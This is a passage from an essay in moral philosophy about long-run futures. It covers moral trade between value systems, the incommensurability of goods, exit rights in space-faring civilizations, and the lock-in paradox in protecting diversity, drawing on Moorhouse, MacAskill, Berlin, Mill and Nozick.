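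Moorhouse and MacAskill are less gloomy than the narrow target might suggest. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. He now says 5–10%, partly because of moral trade, which they discuss in "Convergence and Compromise". Suppose most people would be satisfied if the Milky Way became a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority takes our galaxy and the minority takes the others, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also agree on a hybrid. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

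People can only trade on behalf of a value system if someone still holds it, so trade is a reason to keep minority value systems going, at least until the deals are done. The minority could be tiny. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider fractions as small as one in a million people, or about 8,000 today. This argument values diversity as a means to trade, but trade may also reduce diversity. For example, if people who value bliss and people who value wisdom agree to fill the universe with blissful sages, there will be one kind of life where there might have been two.

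Trade works badly when two groups want to use the same things in incompatible ways. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, so each has less to gain from a deal with the other than from one with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. People can also bargain by making threats. If Bob hates cruelty to animals, someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats they could, and bad things counted a hundred times as much as good ones, the future as a whole would be worse than extinction. More civilizations would mean more opportunities for trade, but also more parties who could make threats.

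### Without a single scale

These percentages all depend on a complete ranking of possible futures, which Moorhouse and MacAskill admit is "a very substantive assumption". Berlin would have rejected it. If liberty, solidarity and contemplation cannot be measured on a common scale, a mixed future may not achieve any definite percentage of the possible value.

This supports the case for a mixed future less than a pluralist might hope. As with the nine societies, it may be impossible to rank a universe devoted entirely to liberty against one with an equal mixture of the three goods. A pluralist can then deny that the mixture wastes most of the possible value, but people who want liberty everywhere can defend their future in the same way.

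Pluralists also have to worry about civilizations wasting resources in pursuit of their own goods. If every civilization in the mixture could achieve ten times as much of its own good with the same resources, the current mixture is worse than the one they could achieve, however anyone weighs the goods. Even a single good may be a narrow target. A civilization that misunderstood contemplation might devote a whole galaxy to it and achieve hardly any.

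### Experiments whose subjects cannot leave

The residents of New Harmony could go elsewhere when the community failed. Nozick saw that leaving gets harder the longer people stay, and thought "don't join" was a better answer to a critic than "leave". He suggested that members could sign contracts entitling them to compensation if their community changed, and use the money to move away. Children don't sign such contracts, and Nozick thought they would somehow have to learn what other communities existed. He recognised that some communities would want to keep this from them.

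Leaving a civilization would be much harder in space. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so a dissident travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need over forty years to reach it. Digital minds could travel as data, but the people who ran their computers might refuse to send them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that designers could also create digital minds that never complain, and such minds would not ask to leave.

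More experiments mean more chances of disaster, even once they add little to discovery. If each society independently had a 1% chance of becoming a prison for its members, adding fifty societies would mean a 39% chance that at least one of them did. Some of the views in "No Easy Eutopia" limit how much good things can add up to and count bad things separately. On these views, one such prison could matter enormously, because a single star system's worth of suffering could keep a civilization spread over 10²² stars from being mostly great.

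A common authority could insist that everyone has a real chance to leave. It would have to inspect every civilization, keep transport open, and make sure that all children knew about the alternatives. The monks' way of life might survive this, but one that depends on nobody having heard of any other would not. Anyone who values diversity for the sake of individuality should accept that loss. For someone who cares about coverage, the loss would matter, though it would probably be worth accepting.

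### Protecting diversity for ever

Making diversity permanent would itself be a kind of value lock-in. In his 2022 book, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Forethought's list of what a viatopia might need contains the same tension. It includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, but also enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that keep them possible.

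How bad this would be depends on what the protection fixes. A rule that fifty civilizations must each keep their present values would lock in fifty systems instead of one. Forbidding civilizations to conquer each other or imprison their own members fixes much less, since every civilization could change completely while obeying the rule. That rule still isn't neutral, because Machiavelli's Romans, who prized military glory, could not have lived fully by their ideals under it.

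The protection could lapse every thousand years unless most civilizations renewed it. That would keep it open to argument but would also give an ambitious civilization a date to prepare for. It seems better to protect diversity for too long than to stop too early, because separate civilizations can merge later, but a merged one may not be able to recover what it lost. This reason still depends on diversity being useful, and it weakens as people become surer of what they want.

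A reader of the Forethought essay suggested that society should never treat any answer about how to live as final. Mill would have approved, but on a linear view this could lose a lot of value. If a society waits for certainty before committing most of its resources, and never becomes certain, most of those resources will never do any good. It could avoid this by committing them gradually and keeping some in reserve.

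Suppose after ten thousand years the members of all fifty civilizations have studied one another's lives and all want to merge, though they are free to refuse. Nozick's authority would let them merge as long as anyone could found a new community afterwards, and Mill would probably agree. A guardian with orders to preserve every value system would have to stop them.
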